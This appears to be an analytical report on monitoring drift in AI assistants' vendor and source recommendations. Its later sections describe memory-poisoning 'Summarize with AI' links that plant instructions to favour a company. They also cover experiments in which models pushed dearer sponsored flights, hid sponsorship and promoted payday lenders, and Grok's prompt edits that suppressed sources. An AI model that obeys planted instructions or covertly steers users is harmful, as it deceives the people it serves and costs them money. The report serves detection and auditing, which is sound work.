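All of these rules assume that the assistant keeps citing about as many sources as before, but ChatGPT began citing fewer in spring 2026. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell tracking or marketing advice, though several of them saw the same fall. Promptwatch's *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3* dates it to around 4 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3, and finds it even among answers for which ChatGPT searched the web. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Is Citing Fewer Sites, Data Shows* reports that the consultancy Resoneo, using 400 prompts a day, saw the average fall from 19 domains per answer to 15. Server logs from several websites, which don't depend on anyone's prompts, also showed fewer visits by ChatGPT's crawler over the same period.

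seoClarity, which followed five countries, describes a first drop on 8 March and a larger one on 19 April. By late April, citations had fallen by 86 to 94% since February in all five countries, although seoClarity also says that Italy was already recovering. In May they returned to nearly their old level. The marketing agency Omniscient Digital disagrees and says that fewer citations are the new normal. There had been an earlier swing as well. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* has ChatGPT's citations per answer rising from 3.9 to 12 between November and early December 2025 and then falling to about 9 by the end of January.

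The trackers' totals can't be compared with one another, so only changes within a single tracker's series are meaningful. For ChatGPT, the totals range from three or four domains per answer to about 30 sources, and SISTRIX reported both figures.

A plausible explanation for the March drop is that the new model relied less on web search. In release notes quoted by Omniscient Digital, OpenAI described it as "less likely to overindex on web results". Jiang and colleagues' records from the ChatGPT website are consistent with this. GPT-5.2 Instant wrote an average of 2.4 search queries and retrieved 39 main candidate pages per answer, compared with 1.1 queries and 19 pages for GPT-5.3 Instant. The average number of pages cited barely changed, from 5.9 to 5.6. The older model answered only 32 of the 80 questions before OpenAI withdrew it, so the two models' sets of questions don't match exactly.

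A fall like this sets off nearly every alert about lost sources at once. seoClarity found that the share of US answers without any citation rose from 28% to 48% in March. A site that appears in every answer with citations would drop from 72% of all answers to 52%. In Germany, the share without citations rose from 41% to 85% in April, so the same site would drop from 59% to 15%. The mix of source types can also shift if ChatGPT stops searching for some kinds of question before others. When citations come back, they set off the alerts for new domains and new core sources. A customer with 100 questions could receive hundreds of alerts from a single cause.

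The monitor should therefore check the share of answers without citations, and the number of citations in the answers that have some, before checking individual websites. Detecting the rise from 28% to 48% takes 89 answers in each period, so 100 questions a week are enough. If either figure changes, the monitor should send a single alert about the whole service and hold back alerts about individual sites. Meanwhile, it can compare citation shares among the answers that still cite something to see whether one website has lost more than the rest.

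SISTRIX found no clear trend in turnover, even though its 17 weeks of data included the March drop. Churn-in does not count lost sources, and SISTRIX kept only the ChatGPT prompts that consistently had sources. It may therefore have excluded questions for which ChatGPT stopped citing anything.

An alert about sources is also weak evidence that the recommendations have changed. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and scored how similar their lists of items were, with 1 meaning identical lists in the same order. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question scored 0.73 on average. The average was only 0.82 when both answers had used the same search query and cited the same domains. ChatGPT also names many brands that none of its cited pages mention, so a monitor has to count brands separately from sources.

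## Vendor lists: what 2,961 repeated requests show

Assistants give a different list of vendors nearly every time someone asks for one. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), Rand Fishkin, the audience-research company's co-founder, presents an experiment he published that January with Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, which sells AI tracking. Six hundred volunteers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI (AI Overviews, or AI Mode where no overview appeared) 12 fixed questions on subjects such as chef's knives, cancer hospitals and science fiction novels. They made 2,961 runs in November and December 2025, or 60 to 100 per question on each assistant, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*.

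Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* puts the chance of getting the same list twice at under 1 in 100, and the chance of getting it in the same order at about 1 in 1,000. For Google's AI, Fishkin gives 1 in 124 and 1 in 1,429, and says it would take 124 requests to see one list twice. If 1 in 124 is the chance that any two answers match, a repeat should appear much sooner, because 100 answers form 4,950 pairs and about 40 of them would match. But a monitor that compares today's list with yesterday's checks only one pair, so it would report a change on 123 days out of 124.

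Individual brands recurred much more reliably than whole lists. The three most frequently named brands for a question appeared on average in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 73% of Claude's and 68% of Google's. Brands can recur this often even when whole lists rarely match. Suppose an assistant knows ten accounting programs and includes each one in 70% of its answers, independently of the others. Two answers will both include or both omit a given program with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and will agree on all ten with probability 0.58¹⁰ ≈ 0.004. The lists would match in only about one in 230 pairs, even though each program's 70% rate had stayed the same.

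By design, the volunteers used their own accounts and settings, so the answers reflect differences between people as well as the models' randomness. They are closer to what customers see than answers from a clean test account. This is a drawback for a drift monitor because a change in who is asking can look like a change in the assistant, as it can with real traffic. Answers also vary without personal accounts. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) sent six prompts six times each through an API, and the top recommendation changed on four of the six, including the one about accounting software.

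Gumshoe benefits from the conclusion that prevalence is worth tracking, although the result about order hurts every company that sells AI rankings. Fishkin says in a talk that he was sceptical at first and that SparkToro has no stake in the outcome, but in the same talk he promotes a new SparkToro feature that suggests prompts for tracking tools. The team did publish its raw data.

Checking whether prevalence holds over months takes more than one round of questions. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) put 250 questions about five industries to three models, five times each, in February 2026 and again in September. The share of answers that named each of 50 brands had a rank correlation of 0.994 between the two dates. That correlation would stay high even if a few brands moved by several points. The model names were also the same both times, so the result is little evidence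 of what happens when a provider switches to a new model. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells brand tracking.

### What can serve as a baseline

Prevalence is the obvious choice. If a vendor appears in 30 of 100 answers, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 points either way. Two samples of 100 are too small to detect a rise from 30% to 40% reliably, which takes about 350 answers in each period. (Large relative changes need fewer, as with the doubling from 10% to 20% that took about 104 answers after the change.)

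The order of names is harder to judge. City of Hope, a cancer hospital, appeared in 69 of 71 ChatGPT answers but came first in only a third of them. Fishkin goes too far in concluding that positions are random and that users should treat every name on a list as equal. Chen and Koudas found that when two home internet brands appeared in answers to the same question, the same one came first 78 to 81% of the time, whereas random order would give about half. The ranking in a single answer is useless as a baseline, but the first-choice rate, the share of answers in which a vendor comes first, can be measured like any other prevalence. Taking position into account can also change which vendor leads. In Żatuchin's February data, Deloitte appeared in slightly more answers about consulting than McKinsey, but McKinsey was well ahead once earlier positions counted for more.

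The number of vendors per answer should have a baseline too, because a shorter list lowers nearly every vendor's prevalence. If lists shrink from eight vendors to six, the average vendor loses a quarter of its mentions, and a monitor tracking 200 vendors could send dozens of alerts about one change in style. The total number of different vendors across a sample is less convenient because it grows with the number of answers, so it can be compared only between samples of equal size.

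| Quantity | Change | Answers needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 30% → 40% | 353 |
| First-choice rate | 33% → 23% | 313 |
| Vendors per answer | 8 → 7 on average | 142 |

The last row assumes a standard deviation of three vendors between answers. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports standard deviations of 2.1 to 3.7 for Gemini's answers to a question about gifts.

Tracking companies often run each prompt only a few times, which can be too few to detect even a large difference in the answers to one question. In *The Dice Roll Method*'s simulations of a single question under two conditions, five runs per condition detected a large difference only 15 to 19% of the time. Reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs. The paper also reports a reliability of 0.96 out of 1 for the number of brands named, based on five runs of each of 250 different questions. That figure can make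 five runs look sufficient, but it measures how well the runs distinguish one question from another, which is easy when some questions attract many brands and others few.

### Turning answers into vendor names

To count vendors, a program first has to find their names in the text, usually with a dictionary that maps each spelling, abbreviation and product name to a vendor. In the knife answers, SparkToro's team treated "Victorinox Pro" and "Victorinox Fibrox Pro" as one product and counted seven Wüsthof models in one answer as a single mention of Wüsthof. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) also counts each brand once per answer, at its highest position, so a vendor with three products on the list doesn't push the next vendor down two places.

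Repeated answers look more different than they are when variants of the same name are counted separately. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that two ChatGPT answers to the same query had 18% of their products in common, but also reports that the assistants name products inconsistently, for example "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14". Schulte and colleagues, who searched the answers for 32 to 51 known brands per market, found a 44% overlap between ChatGPT answers from the same day. The two studies asked different questions, so merging names explains only part of the gap.

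Analysts must decide whether naming a subsidiary counts as naming its parent company. Żatuchin left "AWS" out of the dictionary entry for Amazon the retailer because an answer that recommends Amazon's cloud service does not recommend its shop. An analyst who wanted to know about the whole company would include it. Either rule works if it stays the same, but changing it halfway through creates a jump in the data.

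The first version of the program in Żatuchin's study found the consulting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers because it searched for each name as a string of letters, and "ey" also occurs in "they", "key" and "journey". A corrected program found EY in 437 answers, which moved it from first to sixth among ten consulting firms. The new program accepts only whole words and requires capital letters for names that are also ordinary words. For eight difficult names, it also checks the neighbouring words, so that the tax firm H&R Block does not count as the payments company Block. Two AI models judged all 300 matches in a sample correct, but a human check was still pending.

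Such an error looks like drift when the writing style changes. If an update makes answers twice as long, more of them contain "they", and the faulty program's count for EY rises even if the model recommends EY no more often. Formatting changes can also look like drift, because Żatuchin's check for H&R Block fails if the model puts only "Block" in bold. This caused no errors in the February answers, but it could if a new version used bold type differently.

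Missing text can also cause false drift. GPT-5.2 returned 136 empty answers in February, 10.9% of its total, and none in September. If a brand appeared in 80% of the non-empty answers both times, a program that counted the empty ones would report 71% in February and 80% in September. A tenth of GPT-5.2's September answers also reached the length limit, which can cut off the last vendors in a list. The first version of *The Dice Roll Method* mistakenly tested for drift in the number of brands using a field that counted the word "research".

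As with an AI judge, the remedy is to run one version of the dictionary over the stored answers from both periods and have a person check some from each. If the person finds no extraction errors in 50 answers, the true error rate is probably below 6%. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), the extraction rules agreed with a human reader on 87 to 97% of replies in three samples. If accuracy fell from 97% to 87% between two periods, the error alone could look like a 10-point change in a vendor's prevalence.

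### Brands that no cited page names

Monitoring citations does not replace this work. Chen and Koudas checked whether the pages that ChatGPT cited supported the brands it named in its answers about home internet. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that was not in the question, no cited page named that brand. Some of these names may still have come from the web, because ChatGPT retrieved an average of 26 pages per question and cited only three. But Chen and Koudas also asked the same model, without search, which brands it would recommend. At equal support from cited pages, the brands it recommended without search had 5.8 times the odds of appearing in the answer compared with other brands, so some of the brands in its answers seem to come from what the model learned in training.

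In a controlled experiment, the models ranked five products from descriptions that kept the same facts, wording and length, with only the brand names shown or hidden. The baseline was the difference between the results of two identical prompts, to allow for chance. Showing the names changed how often products reached the top three by 2.1 times the baseline for the ChatGPT model and 3.3 times for the Gemini model. With the ChatGPT model, showing the names lowered the cable provider Spectrum's top-three rate by 33 points and raised Google Fiber's by 12.

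The vendors' names affected the answers even when the models were told that the names had been assigned at random. The ChatGPT model placed the same description in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Both models are small, and larger models may rely less on names.

A new version of a model could therefore move a vendor up or down while the search results and citations stay the same. A monitor can test for this by storing a set of product descriptions and repeatedly having the model rank them with and without names. If only the ranking with names changes, the model's associations with a brand have probably changed.

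Citations are a better warning for little-known vendors. Chen and Koudas also studied questions about proposal software for architecture and engineering firms, a market on which ChatGPT's model had little information. When ChatGPT cited an outside page that named one of these vendors, the odds that the answer also named it were about 40 times higher, compared with about four times higher for home internet providers. So a small software company has more reason than a national brand to watch the review sites that mention it.

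### Locating the change

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) offers a four-part model for narrowing down why a vendor's prevalence changed: match (whether a page fits the question), exposure (whether the assistant's search brings up evidence for the vendor), selection (whether the assistant then names the vendor) and prior (how often it names the vendor without visible evidence). Tannenbaum works for Aiso, which sells this kind of analysis, and used 34,960 GPT and Gemini answers from 75 Aiso projects between June and September 2026.

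For monitoring, the last three parts fit into one equation:

prevalence = E × S + (1 − E) × P

E is the share of answers that cite the vendor's own website, S is the share of those answers that name the vendor, and P is the share of the other answers that name it. The table shows three ways the overall share of answers naming an invented vendor could fall from 56% to 44%.

| | Website cited (E) | Named when cited (S) | Named when not cited (P) | Prevalence |
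|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 80% | 40% | 56% |
| Search finds the website less often | 10% | 80% | 40% | 44% |
| Model passes over the vendor more often | 40% | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| Vendor appears less without its own website | 40% | 80% | 20% | 44% |

A citation monitor would detect only the first of these falls. P covers every answer that doesn't cite the vendor's own pages, so in the last case the model may have changed, or the assistant may have stopped finding a review site that named the vendor. Asking the question again with search turned off helps distinguish these causes. A sudden rise in S or P could also come from deliberate promotion, but these figures alone cannot prove it.

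In Tannenbaum's data, when the search queries did not contain the vendor's name, GPT models named the vendor in 49.0% of answers that cited its website and 2.8% of those that didn't. For Gemini the figures were 58.4% and 3.8%. The gap remained when Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same prompt, at 40 points for GPT and 49 for Gemini. This doesn't show that the citation caused the mention, because an assistant may choose a vendor first and then look up its website. Fishkin argues that most citations come about this way. Tannenbaum presents the equation as a diagnostic tool and makes no causal claim.

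P can be high for established brands. In 160 ChatGPT answers to questions from another project, one competitor appeared 74 times, although ChatGPT cited its website only seven times. P can also change with the model. Without a citation or a search for its name, the vendor appeared in 1.8% of answers from GPT-5 nano and 6.3% of answers from GPT-5.4. The new model is the most likely explanation, but the mix of clients may also have differed between the two.

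### One prompt or many wordings

A monitor that repeats one prompt precisely measures the answers to that prompt, but few users will type it. SparkToro asked people to write their own prompt asking for headphones for a relative who travels, and almost no two of the 142 prompts were alike. Gumshoe ran them through seven families of models. Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple appeared in 55 to 77% of the 994 answers, and Fishkin says the pattern looked almost the same as when one prompt ran a hundred times. But each prompt ran only once per model family, which is too few times to separate the effect of the wording from chance.

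Other evidence also suggests that rewording a question adds little variation. When Chen and Koudas reworded the question but kept the product descriptions fixed, the rankings changed only slightly more than when the same question was repeated. But a change in what the user wants can change which brands appear. Search Engine Land notes that asking about headphones for gaming or podcasting brought up other brands. The monitor should therefore keep results for "accounting software for a freelancer" separate from those for "accounting software for a firm with five employees".

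How many wordings to use depends on how much they differ. Suppose a vendor's prevalence averages 30% across all the ways users might ask, with a standard deviation of 15 points between wordings. With k randomly chosen wordings and n answers in total, the variance of the estimate is

0.15² / k + (0.3 × 0.7 − 0.15²) / n

The first term comes from the choice of wordings, and more answers to the same wordings cannot reduce it.

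| 100 answers spent on | 95% margin for users in general |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 times | ±31 points |
| 10 wordings, 10 times each | ±13 points |
| 100 wordings, once each | ±9 points |

Gumshoe's guidance on sample size, as Fishkin describes it, does not seem to allow for this. It recommends running ten prompts in seven phrasings on seven models, which gives 490 answers, for a margin of 5 points. It recommends 20 such rounds for a margin of 1 point. The later rounds reduce random variation but still cover only ten prompts. Pooling seven models also hides changes in any one of them.

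Detecting drift is easier than estimating what all users see, provided that the monitor reuses the same wordings. Differences between wordings then affect both periods equally and largely cancel out, so about 350 answers are still enough to detect a rise from 30% to 40%. With the variation assumed above, a monitor that used ten new wordings every month would detect that rise only about a third of the time, however many answers it collected.

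Using several wordings also helps detect changes that affect only some of them. If an update raises the share of answers naming the vendor from 30% to 80% for only two of ten wordings, a monitor that uses one wording has an 80% chance of having picked an unaffected one. With 35 answers to each of the ten, checking each wording separately would very probably detect the jump, even with a significance threshold of 0.5% to allow for ten tests. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% for each wording separately would take about 3,500 answers per period. At the token price assumed earlier, that would cost about $21 before search fees. A business might pay that for its most important question, but is unlikely to pay it for hundreds.

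## Vendors promoted by hidden instructions or sponsorship

A vendor can also start to appear in more answers because a company has planted an instruction to recommend it or has paid for the recommendation. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were trying to plant such instructions in individual users' assistants. (Microsoft sells both an assistant, Copilot, and security software that can search for the links involved.)

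### Links that write to an assistant's memory

The instructions came through "Summarize with AI" buttons that some websites place next to their articles. Each button links to an assistant such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude, and the web address contains a prompt. When a reader clicks the button, the assistant opens in the reader's account and runs the prompt. The prompts that Microsoft found contained instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or the best choice in its field. If the assistant saves this in its user memory, it can influence the answer when the reader asks for accounting software weeks later.

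Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts planted whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools generate the buttons, so website owners need little technical skill to add them.

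These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note, or how often a saved note changed a recommendation. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that several tricks reported earlier no longer work. The links came from email, so the count also doesn't show how common such buttons are on the web.

An organisation can check whether it has been targeted by searching its emails, chat messages and click logs for links that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember", "trusted source", "in future conversations" or "cite". The click logs are the most useful, since an unopened link does no harm. Microsoft gives no false alarm rate for these searches, but some false alarms will occur because harmless prompts also ask assistants to cite sources. The searches will also miss prompts that use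 other words.

Microsoft advises individual users to check where a link leads before clicking, to review the memories their assistant has stored, and to delete any they don't recognise. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. The explanation is much weaker evidence than the stored memories, because a model can give plausible reasons for a choice without mentioning the memory that influenced it.

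### Finding a change in one person's answers

A drift monitor that uses a clean test account will never detect such a change, however many probes it sends, because the account doesn't contain the affected person's memories.

Sampling all users' answers together barely helps to detect promotion that reaches only a few of them. Suppose 1% of users have a planted note, and a vendor appears in 90% of the answers they receive and 30% of everyone else's. The vendor's overall prevalence rises from 30% to 30.6%, and a monitor would need about 92,000 answers in each period to detect that increase.

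Inspecting the stored memories is the easiest remedy. A user can do it in minutes, and a provider could search all stored memories for notes that praise the same company in nearly the same words, since genuine preferences would rarely produce such similar notes. But an inspection does not show whether a note changes any answers.

Comparing a user's answers with and without memory measures the effect. In the example above, 15 answers with memory and 15 without would reveal the difference about 90% of the time. But the difference alone does not prove tampering. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT considers memory and custom instructions when it selects products, so someone who once mentioned having five employees should get a different list. Deleting only the suspicious note, keeping the rest of the memory, and asking again is therefore a better test. Researchers could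 use the same method to measure what Microsoft did not, by opening one of the links in a test account and comparing its answers with those of an identical account without the note.

Neither method measures how many people a planted note has reached. Measuring that requires sampling real users' answers, with their consent. If 1% of users have a planted note, a group of 100 volunteers has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 500 has a 99% chance. The analyst has to compare each volunteer's answers with the answers that person gets with memory turned off, because an average over the whole group would hide the few affected people. The volunteers in SparkToro's experiment used their own accounts but contributed only about five answers each, which is too few for this comparison. Privacy is easier to protect if a program on the volunteer's device extracts the vendor names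 and sends only those.

### Experiments with a known sponsor

An outsider who sees a model recommend a vendor more often usually can't tell whether anyone paid for it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the sponsors themselves. They had 23 models from seven families act as a travel site's booking assistant, with a system prompt that encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not order them to. The researchers picked these airlines at random for each trial so that a model's existing tendency to recommend a particular brand would not be mistaken for an effect of sponsorship.

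In the first experiment, the model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. In the second, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and Wu and colleagues checked whether the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. These are the averages for five of the models:

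| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Interrupted a booking with a sponsored flight | Hid the price when it did so | Hid the sponsorship when it did so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 0% | 98% |

(The 74% for Claude comes from the paper's detailed results. Its text gives lower figures, 28% and 50% for two types of user.)

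Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. On average, they did so for 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, so a monitor's results can depend on what its probes reveal about the user. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a monitor that only checked facts would have found nothing wrong.

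The last experiment used a harmful product. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders in more than 60% of answers, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1%.

These results show what models do when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor, but they are not evidence that any provider makes such requests. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* reports that, as of May 2026, no documented live system was known to openly auction places inside the text of answers. But any business that builds a shopping assistant on a hosted model could add a request to favour a sponsor to its system prompt.

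### A replication that first went wrong

In May 2026, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the dearer sponsored flight in 47% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53%. The team's first attempt, written from the published description alone, had given very different numbers because of three errors that produced no warning:

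- The AI judge had a limit of 64 tokens. Judges that reason before answering used up the limit before they gave a label, and the program recorded the result as "unclear". The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%, when Wu and colleagues' results had suggested about 65%.
- Several models returned their answers in a data field meant for reasoning. The program stored an empty reply, which lowered the measured rate of interrupted bookings.
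- The judge read the models' reasoning as well as their answers. The reasoning quoted the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as telling the user. The rate of hidden sponsorship came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

In a long-running monitor, any of these errors could look like drift. For example, if someone replaced the judge with a reasoning model but kept the old token limit, sponsored recommendations would seem to disappear suddenly. To prevent this, the monitor should count empty and unlabelled answers separately and regularly test the judge on anchors, as Li's monitor does.

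The choice of judge also affects the measured rate when everything works. For the same 1,000 replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with the open model gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. Comparing figures from two studies is therefore a poor way to detect drift. Maier and colleagues found a rate of 45% for GPT-4o and calculated about 71% from Wu and colleagues' regression. They think OpenAI had most likely changed the model offered under that name, but other differences between the two experiments could also explain the gap.

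The 71% figure is doubtful. The regression gives each model an intercept, which measures the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor. Maier and colleagues treated the intercepts as log-odds, but all of them lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities would. Claude 4.5 Opus has an intercept of 0, which as a log-odds would mean a rate of 50%, far above the 28% that Wu and colleagues observed. If the intercepts are probabilities, the values that Maier and colleagues report as a close match for GPT-3.5, 0.81 and 0.86, don't match either, because a log-odds of 0.81 is a probability of 69%.

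The effect of wealth did replicate, as all ten open models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended it 10–15% of the time when the user had $500 and about 90% of the time when the user had $200,000. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference to its recommendations.

Maier and colleagues then tested what users can do about it. Asking for a neutral comparison table first, and then for the cheapest acceptable flight, cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% on the open models and from 53% to zero on the OpenAI models. Much of this drop may come from the request for the cheapest flight, which largely determines the answer. But a prompt that only told the model to disregard instructions to favour sponsors, without mentioning price, also cut the rates to 3.7% and 1.5%. Monitoring probes that request a careful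 comparison may therefore miss a bias that affects people who simply ask what to buy.

Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products, arguing that only safety training can help because people in financial distress are unlikely to compare offers. However, they did not test the prompts in their experiment on payday loans. In that experiment, the two OpenAI models named payday lenders or their loans in 200 of 200 answers to people in financial distress, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Their program counted even answers that warned against the lenders. They put this overcount below 2% after reading 30 answers, but even 30 answers without an error would only show that it is probably below 10%. The result also doesn't apply to every model, since Claude 4.5 Opus's rate was near zero in the original study.

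### Planting a sponsor to test a monitor

A team can use the same method to test whether its vendor monitor works, much as Kaplan trained models on known amounts of harmful answers. The team copies its assistant, adds an instruction to favour one vendor, and mixes the copy's answers with ordinary ones in a known proportion before they reach the monitor. It should choose the vendor at random and not tell the people who read the alerts.

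Suppose the vendor normally appears in 30% of answers and the instruction raises this to 80%. The table shows how many answers the monitor should need in each period to detect the change with 80% power.

| Share of answers from the sponsored copy | Vendor's prevalence | Answers needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 12 |
| 50% | 55% | 58 |
| 20% | 40% | 353 |
| 10% | 35% | 1,372 |
| 2% | 31% | about 33,200 |

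The team can then check whether the monitor performs as calculated. With 353 answers per period and a 20% share, it should raise an alert in about 16 of 20 trials. A working monitor would raise fewer than 12 alerts only about 1% of the time, so one that does probably has a fault in how it collects answers, extracts names or calculates the result. The team also needs trials without a sponsor, because a monitor that always raises an alert would pass this test.

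The planted instructions should change more than how often the vendor is named. The models Wu and colleagues tested also left out prices and didn't mention the sponsorship, and a monitor that counts only names would miss both.

Sponsorship can also reach an assistant through the web pages it reads. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents in a simulated shop, moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised the number of times a GPT-5.6 model bought it from 0 to 48 out of 60. A team whose assistant searches the web should therefore plant some sponsored results in its searches too. Neither test shows whether the monitor would detect a preference that a provider had trained into the model.

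User complaints are unlikely to reveal hidden promotion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose a free e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored title 61% of the time when an AI assistant promoted it and 22% of the time with an ordinary search engine. Most did not notice the steering, and fewer than 10% detected it when the model had instructions to conceal it. Labelling the titles as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect.

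### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic. By 21 October, the ads were running in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the Free and Go plans but not on the more expensive ones. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answers, and that Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads and of unrequested product placements.

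OpenAI says that its ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot change or rank ChatGPT's answers. Its promise about product recommendations became narrower in November 2026. AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* reports that OpenAI removed a statement from its shopping page that product results were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". The page still says that product results are not ads, and it does not list payment as a factor in which products appear. The change leaves room for paid partnerships but is not evidence of any. AdExchanger also reports that Amazon now openly sells brands a way to affect relevant AI search results.

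Outsiders can check where ads appear and whether they carry a label. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, know of only one audit of live chatbot ads. It found that ChatGPT displayed the ads below the answer, as OpenAI says. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 7,583 results pages with an AI Overview and found no sponsored slot inside any of them. But most of its queries were about information or current events, and Google does serve ads in AI Overviews, as Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) note in *Monetizing Intelligence*, so the result is weak evidence about shopping questions.

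Establishing whether advertising influences the answers is much harder. Free users of ChatGPT can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, so a researcher could opt out a random half of a set of test accounts and ask all of them the same questions. With 385 answers from each group, the researcher could probably detect a difference if a vendor appeared in 50% of one group's answers and 40% of the other's. The comparison would miss a partnership that made the vendor appear more often in every account, because the two groups would still match.

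An advertiser could run a stronger test by switching its own campaign on and off in randomly chosen weeks. If the advertiser appeared in more answers whenever the campaign was running, chance and unrelated updates would be unlikely explanations. The test would still miss a deal that does not depend on the campaign. If a sponsorship began before anyone recorded a baseline, later answers would match the baseline and no drift monitor would raise an alert. An investigator could settle such a case only by examining the provider's contracts, system prompts and ranking rules.

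A provider's promises about its own ads also don't cover the outside tools that its assistant calls. Pouryousef and colleagues tested servers that connect to assistants through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such tools. Only 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%) showed evidence of ads. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, 9.3% were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and users see that label only if the model repeats it. Repeating a query returned almost the same ads, but changing only its intent, for example by asking to buy something, replaced many of them. Probes should therefore include questions that someone ready to buy would ask.

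Fixed questions may become less useful as assistants start making suggestions without being asked. OpenAI's assistant dots can do this and can also buy things for its user. On 2 December 2026, Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reported that OpenAI was not yet planning ads for dots but had not ruled them out. The assistant's suggestions depend on what it has learned about each user, so a monitor would need records from consenting users to see them.

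## Grok's prompt changes of 2025: suppressed sources and short-lived faults

A provider's staff can steer an assistant by editing its system prompt, just as a sponsor's instruction can. The best-documented cases involve Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, which also replies to users in public threads on the social network X. Three bad changes in 2025 altered Grok's answers and then disappeared, at least two of them within a day. They barely count as output drift, which is defined as a lasting change, and a monitor built only to detect such changes would probably have missed them.

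### February: an instruction to ignore sources

According to VentureBeat, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok 3's instructions in February 2025. One line told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". TechCrunch (2025) reproduced the effect once, but by the morning of Sunday 23 February Grok was again naming Trump when asked about misinformation. It is unclear how long the line had been in place.

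xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed" xAI's culture. The company reversed the change after users pointed it out.

This fault would have been hard to detect with a general citation monitor, because the line named no website and affected answers on only one subject, and cited sources normally come and go. A better approach is to track the core sources and the names in answers to a few chosen questions. If a fact-checking site normally appears in 95% of answers to "Who spreads the most misinformation on X?", it will be missing from three answers in a row only about once in 8,000 times (0.05³) if nothing has changed. This test needs a stable core of sources, which ChatGPT, for one, usually lacks. Names can be used when the sources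 vary too much. If Musk or Trump appears in 80% of answers before the change and 10% after it, comparing ten answers from each period would reveal the drop about 84% of the time.

Someone has to choose the questions beforehand, but that isn't hard here because the subjects most at risk are those the operator has an interest in, such as its owner, products, rivals and critics.

The same monitoring can also detect new sources. After releasing Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI found that when users asked "What do you think?", the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic and aligned its answer with that, Fortune reported. Monitoring would have shown Musk's posts as a new core source for questions of opinion.

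### May: a subject nobody had asked about

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an employee changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. For several hours that day, the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, so users noticed at once.

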